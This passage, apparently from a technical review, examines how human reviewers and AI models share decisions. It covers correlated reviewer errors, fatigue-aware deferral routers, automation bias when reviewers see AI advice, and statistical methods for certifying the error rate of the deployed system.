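Anna and the model agree on 87% of cases, mostly because she copies it. The formula assumes independent errors, so this agreement raises the estimates for both of them and lowers Ben's. Ben's reviews would then appear to make the system worse under the break-even rule, and a router that used these estimates would stop sending cases to him, even though he is the best reviewer on the team.

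More data doesn't fix this. Suppose two reviewers and a model all give the same wrong answer on a misleading 20% of cases, and each is right 95% of the time, independently, on the rest. Each one's true accuracy is 76%, but the formula estimates 96%. Three excellent raters could produce the same answers if the correct labels on the misleading cases were reversed, so no method that uses only the answers can tell the two situations apart. Planted cases and later outcomes can, because they add information from outside the group.

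Shared errors can leave the estimated gain intact, because an error that the model and the reviewer make equally often cancels out of $M_i-H_i$. But they still hide how many wrong decisions the finished system makes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that studies of AI-suggested labels often judge quality by agreement between annotators, which can overstate quality when the annotators have all seen the same suggestion.

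### Errors that grow with the workload

A reviewer's accuracy may also change during the day. If it depends only on the time, ranking is still exact, because sending one case to a reviewer doesn't affect their accuracy on another. Each gain uses the reviewer's expected loss at the time the case arrives. The guarantee fails when accuracy depends on how many cases people review, for instance because more cases leave less time for each.

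Suppose there are 20 equal cases and the model errs on each with probability 0.30. If reviewers check $k$ cases, they err on each with probability $0.05+0.01k$, so the total gain is $k(0.25-0.01k)$.

| Cases reviewed | Reviewer error | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 1.56 |
| 13 | 0.18 | 1.56 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Reviewing all 20 cases averts no more errors than reviewing five. The break-even rule doesn't show this, because the reviewers are more accurate than the model even when they review all 20. The rule compares reviewing a set of cases with reviewing none, and doesn't measure whether one more review would help.

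If people already review $k$ cases, the next one adds $0.24-0.02k$. This amount falls as $k$ grows, so the objective is submodular, but it is negative from $k=13$ onwards, so the objective isn't monotone. The standard theorem that greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$ of the best possible value requires both properties, so it doesn't apply. A greedy algorithm that always fills its budget can lose all the gain from review. If the reviewer's error grew by 0.0125 per case instead of 0.01, reviewing all 20 cases would gain nothing, while reviewing ten would gain 1.25.

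There is still an exact method. Let reviewers have an error probability of $H_i+f(k)$ on case $i$, where the added error $f(k)$ depends only on the number of cases reviewed. The gain from a set $S$ of $k$ cases is then

$$\sum_{i\in S}(M_i-H_i)-k\,f(k).$$

For a given $k$, the second term is the same for every set, so the best set consists of the $k$ cases with the largest $M_i-H_i$. Computing this total for every $k$ from zero up to the budget and keeping the largest gives the best set overall. In the six-case example, suppose that each review after the first adds 0.02 to the reviewer's error on every case. Two reviews then gain $0.48-0.04=0.44$, while three gain $0.53-0.12=0.41$. The third review still has a positive gain after its own added error, but the error it adds to the other two reviews is larger than that gain.

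If a heavy workload increases reviewer errors more on some cases than on others, sorting the cases again for each $k$, using the errors expected at that workload, is still exact. But the organisation has to know how errors change with workload, and fatigue must depend only on the number of cases reviewed. If one difficult case tires a reviewer as much as five easy ones, the best set for a given $k$ is no longer just the top cases in a sorted list.

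### Training a router to expect fatigue

For streams of cases, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a router called FALCON. It sees the current case and the number $\rho$ of cases the reviewer has already taken in the session. The reviewer's accuracy first rises from $w_0$ to a peak $w_{\text{peak}}$ as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor $w_{\text{base}}$:

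$$w(\rho)=\begin{cases}w_0+(w_{\text{peak}}-w_0)\,(\rho/\rho_1)^2 & \text{if }\rho\le\rho_1,\\[4pt] w_{\text{base}}+\dfrac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{u(\rho-\rho_2)}} & \text{if }\rho>\rho_1.\end{cases}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the workload at the peak, $\rho_2$ is the workload where accuracy falls fastest, and $u$ sets how steep the fall is. Only cases sent to the reviewer add to $\rho$, which resets to zero in each new session.

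Reinforcement learning rewards the router for each correct final decision. To keep deferrals within the review budget, training adds one penalty that grows while the router defers too many cases and another that grows while it defers too few. For example, to have the model decide about 40% of cases, the researchers set the limits on deferral at 55% and 65%. The penalties control the average deferral rate during training but don't set a hard cap for any one day.

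The tests used four image datasets: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and photographs that people had labelled by emotion. FALCON beat four other deferral methods on every dataset. On the everyday objects, its advantage was larger when reviewers tired faster. The scores below are roughly the accuracy in per cent, averaged over all levels of automation, with the same fatigue pattern in training and testing.

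| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

All of these tests used a simulated reviewer, which gave the right label with probability $w(\rho)$, however hard the image was, and otherwise picked a wrong label at random. One test used a curve measured in a 1997 study, in which radiologists' detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But Zhang and colleagues applied that curve to images of colon tissue.

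The simulation also limits how much fatigue-awareness can help. A reviewer who takes $k$ cases in a session has expected accuracies of $w(1),w(2),\dots,w(k)$ on them, whichever cases they are and whenever they arrive. For a fixed number of reviews per session, the best policy is therefore to ignore fatigue and send the cases on which the model is weakest. The fatigue curve matters for choosing that number. At a given level of automation, FALCON's advantage must come from something else, such as picking cases on which the model is weaker or spreading reviews differently across sessions.

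*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) used real people's answers to test routing when reviewers' accuracy changes over time. The researchers examined people who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Nine who had passed the attention checks became more than 10 percentage points less accurate between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers trained routers on the accuracy curves of three annotators, then replayed those people's actual answers in order. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with a router that ignored time, close to the simulated gains of 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

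Most of the improvement came from giving the system the usual pattern in advance. Withholding all feedback about the annotators' recent accuracy lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a simulated annotator departed from the pattern, but the system gets feedback only on cases that people review. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has nearly stopped deferring to a tired reviewer may not detect when that person recovers.

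### Do reviewers really get worse over a session?

In the largest study of real work, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed 360 experts who read mammograms at their own pace and chose their own breaks. Across 200 consecutive readings, the share of cancers they detected didn't change. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms, and the average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Easier cases at the end of the list don't explain this pattern, because in half of the data two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders and both showed it.

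Results look quite different in the laboratory, where people know that no patient depends on their answer. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies, and the later mammography paper lists it among those that observed a decline.

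The field evidence is also mixed. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, detected cancers fell slightly, by 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 readings, and false alarms fell much more. Among 22 airport baggage screeners, performance declined over time only when images arrived quickly. Experts who set their own pace may therefore not tire as FALCON assumes, while content moderators with a fixed hourly quota might. An organisation that borrows a fatigue curve from another job could withhold cases from reviewers who are still doing well.

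### Rare errors

Reviewers miss a larger share of the cases they are looking for when those cases are rare. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues re-analysed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. Panels of reviewers normally reduce such errors, but here a majority vote of up to seven students missed even more, because most of the panel was likely to be wrong.

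This could make reviews affect each other even if nobody gets tired. Ranking by expected gain fills a short queue with cases the AI often gets wrong. A larger budget adds cases it mostly gets right, so errors become rarer in the queue and reviewers may miss more of them, including ones they would have caught before. The same could happen when a vendor improves the model. None of these studies tested this on a deferral queue, but comparing miss rates at two queue lengths would be an easy check.

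Epping and colleagues found a remedy that takes fairly little extra work. They asked some users for the probability that a cell was a blast and used the planted cases to correct first each person's answers and then the average of nine people's answers. The corrected averages missed about 9% of the blasts, compared with 28% for the majority of nine yes-or-no answers, and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Correcting each person's answers without correcting the average led to more missed blasts.

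### Visible AI advice

The calculations so far mostly treat the reviewer's accuracy on a case as independent of whether the model got it right. If reviewers see the model's answer, this is usually false. Let $c$ be the probability that a reviewer is right when the model is right, and $v$ the probability when it is wrong. If the model is right on a share $m$ of the reviewed cases, the reviewer is right on a share $mc+(1-m)v$. By the break-even rule, review helps only if this exceeds $m$, which means that

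$$m\ <\ \frac{v}{v+1-c}.$$

The radiologist experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives measured values for $c$ and $v$. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Right when advice was right | Right when advice was wrong | Review helps if the model's accuracy is below |
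| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The advice was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. At that rate, very experienced readers would be right about 71% of the time and inexperienced ones about 62%, so only the very experienced readers would do better than always accepting the advice. The experiment exaggerates the problem for most real products, because it opened with a run of correct suggestions to build trust and then had a high error rate. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists who saw AI scores found more cancers than those who didn't.

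Newer studies also find that reviewers do worse when the AI's advice is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases with a correct AI risk estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one, and those early in their training were affected most. Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, in which those with access to flawed ChatGPT advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

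People also catch some errors much more easily than others. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI system. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. When people had to correct the figures they rejected, they rejected fewer, including fewer correct ones. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors.

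Reviewers can also come to trust an agent more as it succeeds. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described checking less after an agent had repeatedly done well. Asking reviewers how sure they are may not reveal that they are missing errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because their generic checks couldn't expose them.

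An organisation that shows reviewers the model's answers therefore has to measure $v$ directly by planting wrong answers. A random sample of live cases is a poor substitute. If the model is right 95% of the time, 100 cases contain only about five wrong answers, so a reviewer who approves everything would score about 95%.

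## Can the error rate of the deployed system be certified?

The best possible choice of reviews can still leave many wrong decisions. In the six-case example, the best two reviews lower the expected number of errors to 0.87, an error rate of 14.5%. No budget could bring the rate below 12%, mainly because both the model and the reviewer are unreliable on cases A and D. A guarantee that a selection achieves 63%, or even 100%, of the best possible value only compares it with other selections. An organisation that has promised a regulator at most 3% wrong decisions needs an error certificate, which is an upper bound on the system's error rate that holds with a stated probability.

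### Counting errors on a fresh sample

The usual certificate covers the released cases, meaning those where the model's answer goes out without review. The organisation picks a confidence score and a release threshold, and people review everything below the threshold. It then draws a random sample of released cases that played no part in training the model or choosing the threshold, finds the correct answers, and counts the model's errors. If $k$ of the $n$ sampled answers are wrong, the upper bound $b$ is the solution of

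$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were above $b$, a count this low would have a probability below $\delta$. The bound is therefore below the true rate in at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples.

With $\delta=0.05$, 5 errors in 500 released cases give an upper bound of about 2.1%, about twice the observed rate. A larger sample narrows the difference, so 50 errors in 5,000 cases would give a bound of about 1.3%.

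To bound the error rate of the whole system, the organisation also needs a limit on its reviewers' errors. Suppose people review 20% of cases and are wrong on at most 5% of them. The system's error rate is then at most

$$0.8\times2.1\%+0.2\times5\%\approx2.7\%.$$

The 5% must hold for the difficult cases that the router selects, so it has to be estimated from similarly difficult planted cases or from the later outcomes of such cases. If the 5% is a 95% upper bound, the two bounds hold together with a probability of at least 90%. More than a third of the 2.7% comes from reviewer errors, and a larger sample of released cases wouldn't reduce that part.

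The sample also takes reviewer time. In this example, reviewers check 500 answers to find 5 errors, and they would probably correct far more errors if they spent that time on answers where the model's confidence was low.

### Choosing the threshold from the same sample

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used this bound to choose the threshold as well. Its algorithm sorts a labelled sample by confidence and uses binary search to find the threshold. If the bound at one threshold is below the target error rate, the algorithm next tests a threshold that releases more cases. Otherwise, it tests one that releases fewer.

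Each threshold the search tests adds another chance of being misled by an error count that is low by luck. A search over a sample of $m$ cases takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide $\delta$ by the number of steps. Suppose the 500 released cases come from a sample of 625. The search then takes ten steps, so each bound uses $\delta=0.005$, and 5 errors give an upper bound of 2.8% instead of 2.1%.

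Even this correction may be slightly too small. The proof treats each threshold as fixed, but later thresholds depend on the errors counted at earlier ones, so the search could end at any of 625 places. Dividing $\delta$ by 625 would be safe and give a bound of 3.9%.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) avoids the correction by fixing the list of thresholds in advance. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, computes each bound with the full $\delta$, and stops at the first threshold that fails. It can end at a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if it passes the first such threshold on the list. That threshold doesn't depend on the sample, so the chance of passing it is at most $\delta$. The strictest threshold still has to release enough sampled cases, because even 0 errors in 50 cases give a bound of 5.8%.

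The system uses language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and abstains when it isn't confident enough. It guarantees that, with probability $1-\delta$, its judgments agree with the human majority at a chosen rate on the cases where it doesn't abstain. This treats the majority opinion as correct by definition, which makes sense for preferences but not for medical diagnoses.

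Jung and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with a threshold picked from the observed error rate alone, without the upper bound. They aimed for 90% agreement on comparisons of summaries and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. This system met the target in only 47.5% of runs. Their own method, which also used two cheaper judges, met it in 90.8% of runs, as expected with $\delta=0.1$. It evaluated nearly as many comparisons, 55.7% compared with 57.7% for GPT-4 alone.

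*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) certifies the error rate of a whole dataset, including the cases that experts label. The method asks experts to label a random sample, uses the results to set an uncertainty threshold, and sends every case above it to the experts. With probability $1-\alpha$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the final labels differ from what the experts would have said, which again counts as correct by definition.

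This method needs no correction for trying many thresholds. Releasing more cases never reduces the number of released errors, so the method can go wrong only at the point where the true share of the dataset made up of released errors first exceeds $\varepsilon$. However, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that the error rate among released cases need not move in one direction as the threshold changes. It can fall as more cases are released if the model was wrongly confident about an early group.

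### When the sample's labels are wrong

In most organisations, the "correct" answers in the sample come from the same fallible people who review the live cases. The 5 errors in 500 are therefore only disagreements between the model and a reviewer.

Let $m$ be the model's answer, $h$ the reviewer's and $y$ the correct one. If $m\ne y$, then either the reviewer disagrees with the model, or the reviewer gives the same wrong answer. Therefore

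$$\Pr(m\ne y)\ \le\ \Pr(m\ne h)+\Pr(h\ne y).$$

If reviewers are wrong on up to 5% of the released cases, the bound for those cases rises from 2.1% to 7.1%. The bound for the whole system becomes $0.8\times7.1\%+0.2\times5\%\approx6.7\%$, about two and a half times the 2.7% the organisation would have reported if it had trusted the labels.

The inequality can't be improved without knowing more about the errors. Suppose the model is wrong on 30 of the 500 sampled cases, and the reviewers reject 5 of these answers and approve the other 25. The model is wrong on 6% of cases and the reviewers on exactly 5%, but the measured error rate is 1%. This could happen if reviewers see the model's answer and tend to accept it.

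Independent errors would have the opposite effect. With two possible labels, let $e$ be the model's error rate on released cases, and suppose reviewers err with probability $\rho$ whether or not the model is right. They then disagree with the model on a share

$$e(1-\rho)+(1-e)\rho\ =\ e+\rho\,(1-2e)$$

of cases. This is at least $e$ whenever the model is right more than half the time, so the disagreements overstate the model's errors. The original 2.1% is then still a valid bound for released cases, and 2.7% is still valid for the system.

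An organisation can partly check whether errors are independent. Reviewers who erred independently on 5% of cases would disagree with even a perfect model about 25 times in 500 cases, and the chance of 5 or fewer disagreements would be about one in a million. If they disagree only 5 times, then either they err on far fewer than 5% of these cases or they share the model's errors. These explanations have very different consequences for the certificate.

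Planted wrong answers help decide between them. If reviewers reject a share $v$ of the model's wrong answers, the disagreement rate is at least $ve$, so dividing the 2.1% by $v$ gives a valid bound without assuming independence. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules. At that rate, the bound would be 6.8%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) also uses the rate of false alarms, in a test where an AI judge supplies most of the labels. If the judge rejects a share $v$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones, a true error rate of $\alpha$ appears as $f+(v-f)\,\alpha$, and the test compares the observed rate with this value. For example, with $v=0.7$ and $f=0.01$, a true rate of 3% appears as 3.07%. The organisation has to estimate $v$ and $f$ from cases with known answers, and errors in those estimates weaken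 the certificate too.

Random labelling mistakes can use up a lot of review capacity, but in two tests they did not push the error rate above its limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that flipping 10% of the sample's labels at random cut the share of released answers from 84.9% to 8.5%, which would leave people to review more than nine answers in ten. Flipping 1% lowered the share by only 1.9 percentage points. In a similar test on image descriptions, *IntroConformal* (2026) reports that random flips raised abstention from 25% to 77%. It also warns that a systematic bias among annotators could make the threshold too permissive.

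### An error target can require more reviews than the budget allows

All three methods for choosing a threshold start with a given error target, which then determines the number of reviews. Geifman and El-Yaniv's results for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used earlier, show how quickly that number can rise. Their classifier labeled 93.5% of images correctly, and each certificate held with 99.9% probability.

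| Target for released images | Test images not released | Error rate on released test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 21.4% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 10.3% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.9% |

If people could review 10% of the images, the system could meet the 4% target but would narrowly miss the 3% target. The organisation could instead set the threshold to use the whole review budget and then certify the resulting error rate, but that rate might be higher than the organisation had promised.

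The conflict is sharper when the model is weak. Candès and colleagues used GPT-4o to label news articles by political bias, and it mislabeled 37.7% of them. Even a router that sent experts only wrong answers would need expert labels for at least 33% of the articles to reduce the error rate to 5%. With GPT-4o's stated confidence as the score, the method needed expert labels for 86%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method needed expert labels for only about 40% of the images, using a classifier with an error rate of 21.7%.

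A better uncertainty score therefore reduces the number of expert labels needed to meet an error target. Candès and colleagues also trained a router to choose between answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and learned a new uncertainty score for them. This cut the share of articles needing an expert label from 86% to 58% at the same target. Trusting the model's stated confidence takes less expert work but is unreliable. When GPT-4o labelled headlines about global warming, releasing every answer with a stated uncertainty below 10% left an error rate of 10.1%.

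According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), earlier work guarantees the error rate and then maximises or reports the share of cases released. The paper proposes requiring both an error limit and a minimum released share at a stated confidence. A system can fail this test, which is useful to know before deployment because the organisation then needs a better model, more reviewers or a looser target.

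Some targets are out of reach at any budget. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, write the share of correct final decisions as

$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h,$$

where $c$ is the share of cases released, $a$ is the model's accuracy on them and $a_h$ is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. In their experiment $a_h$ was 0.9 and $a$ stayed below that, so no policy could exceed 90%.

To qualify a complete review policy with the formula, they choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on another. The policy qualifies if a lower confidence bound on $R$ is at least the target. Because the second set wasn't used to choose the threshold, the bound needs no correction for the threshold search. If the policy fails, the organisation can't adjust the threshold and test it again on the same cases.

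Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, with half of the questions in each set. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% by itself and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, but the amount of review depended on how well each system's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. (A system that qualifies at 76% may still be wrong on almost one question in four.)

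No reviewer took part in this experiment, so the 90% is an assumption, and the qualification holds only if it is true. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy would still qualify. In the example with 500 sampled cases, the released cases contribute at most 1.7 percentage points to the system's error rate. A 3% target leaves 1.3 points for the reviewed 20%, so the reviewers must be right on at least 93.4% of their cases.

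### Certifying the choice of reviewer

An organisation may also want to know which of several reviewers to use for a batch of cases. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) certify that a chosen reviewer gets at most $h$ fewer correct answers on a fixed batch than the best option, where the options include keeping the model's original answers. The auditor can see every reviewer's answers and pays to look up the correct ones, called keys.

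Suppose Anna and Ben have reviewed the same 100 cases and given the same answers on 90, so only the other ten can affect which of them is more accurate. The auditor looks up the correct answers to six of those ten and finds Anna right on five and Ben on one, which puts Anna ahead by four. Ben can gain at most four on the remaining four cases, so Anna must be at least as accurate on the batch. In general, the auditor adds each rival's current lead to the most it could still gain, and can stop when no rival's total exceeds $h$. This method requires no probabilities and no assumption about how the cases arose.

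The reviewers in Bui and Mai's experiments were language models. Two of them each answered 803 of 1,000 exam questions correctly alone. When they reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right, one finished with 813 right and the other with 762. Accuracy when working alone was therefore a poor guide to accuracy as a reviewer. On a separate audit set of 700 questions, certifying a choice to within seven correct answers required looking up 223 answer keys on average. Choosing which keys to look up at random required 599, because many were wasted on questions where all the answers agreed.

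A certified choice can still be a bad one. In another test, Bui and Mai compared two procedures that produced figures for 48 reports on electricity demand. The procedures gave different figures in only five reports, and both were wrong in all five, so five keys were enough to prove an exact tie. Recalculating every report showed that each procedure was right in only 8 of the 48.

The method assumes that the keys are correct. A wrong key can change the difference between two reviewers by at most two, so with $w$ wrong keys the chosen reviewer may fall short by up to $h+2w$ answers. With a tolerance of $h=7$, four wrong keys would raise the possible shortfall from 7 answers to 15.

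### When the live cases change

The certificates of Geifman and El-Yaniv, Jung and colleagues, and Chatrath and colleagues all assume that live cases come from the same source as the sample. If the source changes, the bound still holds for the old cases but may not hold for the new ones. Suppose 5% of released cases now come from a new source and the rest are unchanged. In the worst case, the model is wrong on all the new ones, and the bound rises from 2.1% to $0.95\times2.1\%+5\%\approx7.0\%$. Larger changes, such as moving the river classifier of Yu and colleagues to other stations, can make a certificate useless.

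Small changes may do little damage. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested those thresholds on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs and released slightly fewer judgements. Chatrath and colleagues take the cautious view that a material change in the AI system or the population of cases requires a new test.

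The guarantees of Candès and colleagues and of Bui and Mai apply to a fixed batch, so they hold even if it looks nothing like earlier data, but they don't extend to the next batch. In one comparison, audits that looked up keys in different orders certified two different reviewers, whose accuracy on new questions differed by 2.5 percentage points.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a limit on the share of the AI system's errors that escape review, however the stream of cases changes. The error rate of the deployed system still depends on how often the model is wrong. If 10% of errors escape, a model that is wrong on 30% of cases leaves 3% of cases wrong, and a model that is wrong on 2% leaves 0.2%.

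People review every case with a confidence below a threshold $\tau$, and spot-check each of the others with probability $\gamma$. The threshold changes only when a review finds an error:

$$\tau\ \leftarrow\ \tau+\eta\,\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability with which that case was due for review, $\alpha$ is the share of errors allowed to escape, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha=0.10$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\eta=0.01$, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, because it probably stands for about 20 errors among the confident cases. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

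Once the model has made $n$ errors, the expected share that escaped is within $(1/\eta+1/\gamma)/n$ of the target $\alpha$. With these settings the bound is $120/n$, so it guarantees that the expected share is within 5 percentage points of the target only after 2,400 errors. A model that errs on 5% of cases would need 48,000 cases to make that many. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that reviewers never err.

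This rule doesn't cap the number of reviews and may require more than necessary. Gibbs and colleagues also give an algorithm that approaches the lowest achievable review rate in the long run, but it has no cap either. If a change in the cases makes the confidence score useless, people must review about 90% of cases to ensure that only 10% of errors go uncaught. The error guarantee still holds, but the organisation can't keep reviews within a fixed budget.

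*PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) keeps the budget fixed instead. Its method is for an organisation that reviews the cases its model is least sure about but suspects that a new ranking would find more errors. In network security, for example, a detector may confidently label an unfamiliar attack as harmless, so reviewing the least certain cases could miss it.

The new ranking would replace up to a third of the cases in the review queue. The method pairs each proposed case with one it would displace, and people check both cases in randomly chosen pairs. A pair counts for the new ranking if the model was wrong only on the proposed case, and against it if the model was wrong only on the displaced one. The organisation adopts the remaining replacements if the estimated probability that reviewing them would correct more errors than reviewing the cases they displace reaches 95%, and drops them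 if it falls below 5%. These checks count towards the budget. With a budget of 1,000 reviews, a first test of 25 pairs uses 50, but 25 of those cases were already in the old queue, so the test displaces only 25 others.

On four tasks with attacks that the detector hadn't seen in training, the decision used about 5% to 7% of the review budget and always favoured the new ranking. On one task, corrected errors rose from 225 to 328 with the same 2,531 reviews. Tao and Jiang selected these tasks retrospectively, so the results may overstate the method's benefit. A simpler published ranking, used without any test, corrected more errors on two of the four tasks.

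On another dataset, from outside security, the new ranking was worse than the old queue. The method rejected the new ranking after 66 reviews in all 1,800 runs. It corrected 1,097 errors, 23 fewer than the old queue (1,120) and 234 more than the new ranking without a test (863).

The 95% comes from a simplified statistical model and is not a guarantee. Tao and Jiang also don't model reviewer mistakes, which could bias the comparison. The detector tends to be confident on the proposed cases, so reviewers who trust confident answers may miss more of the errors there, which could lead to the rejection of a ranking that would have helped. Even a correct decision shows only that one queue corrects more errors than another. To bound the errors that remain, the organisation would have to use more of its review budget to check a random sample of the cases it releases.
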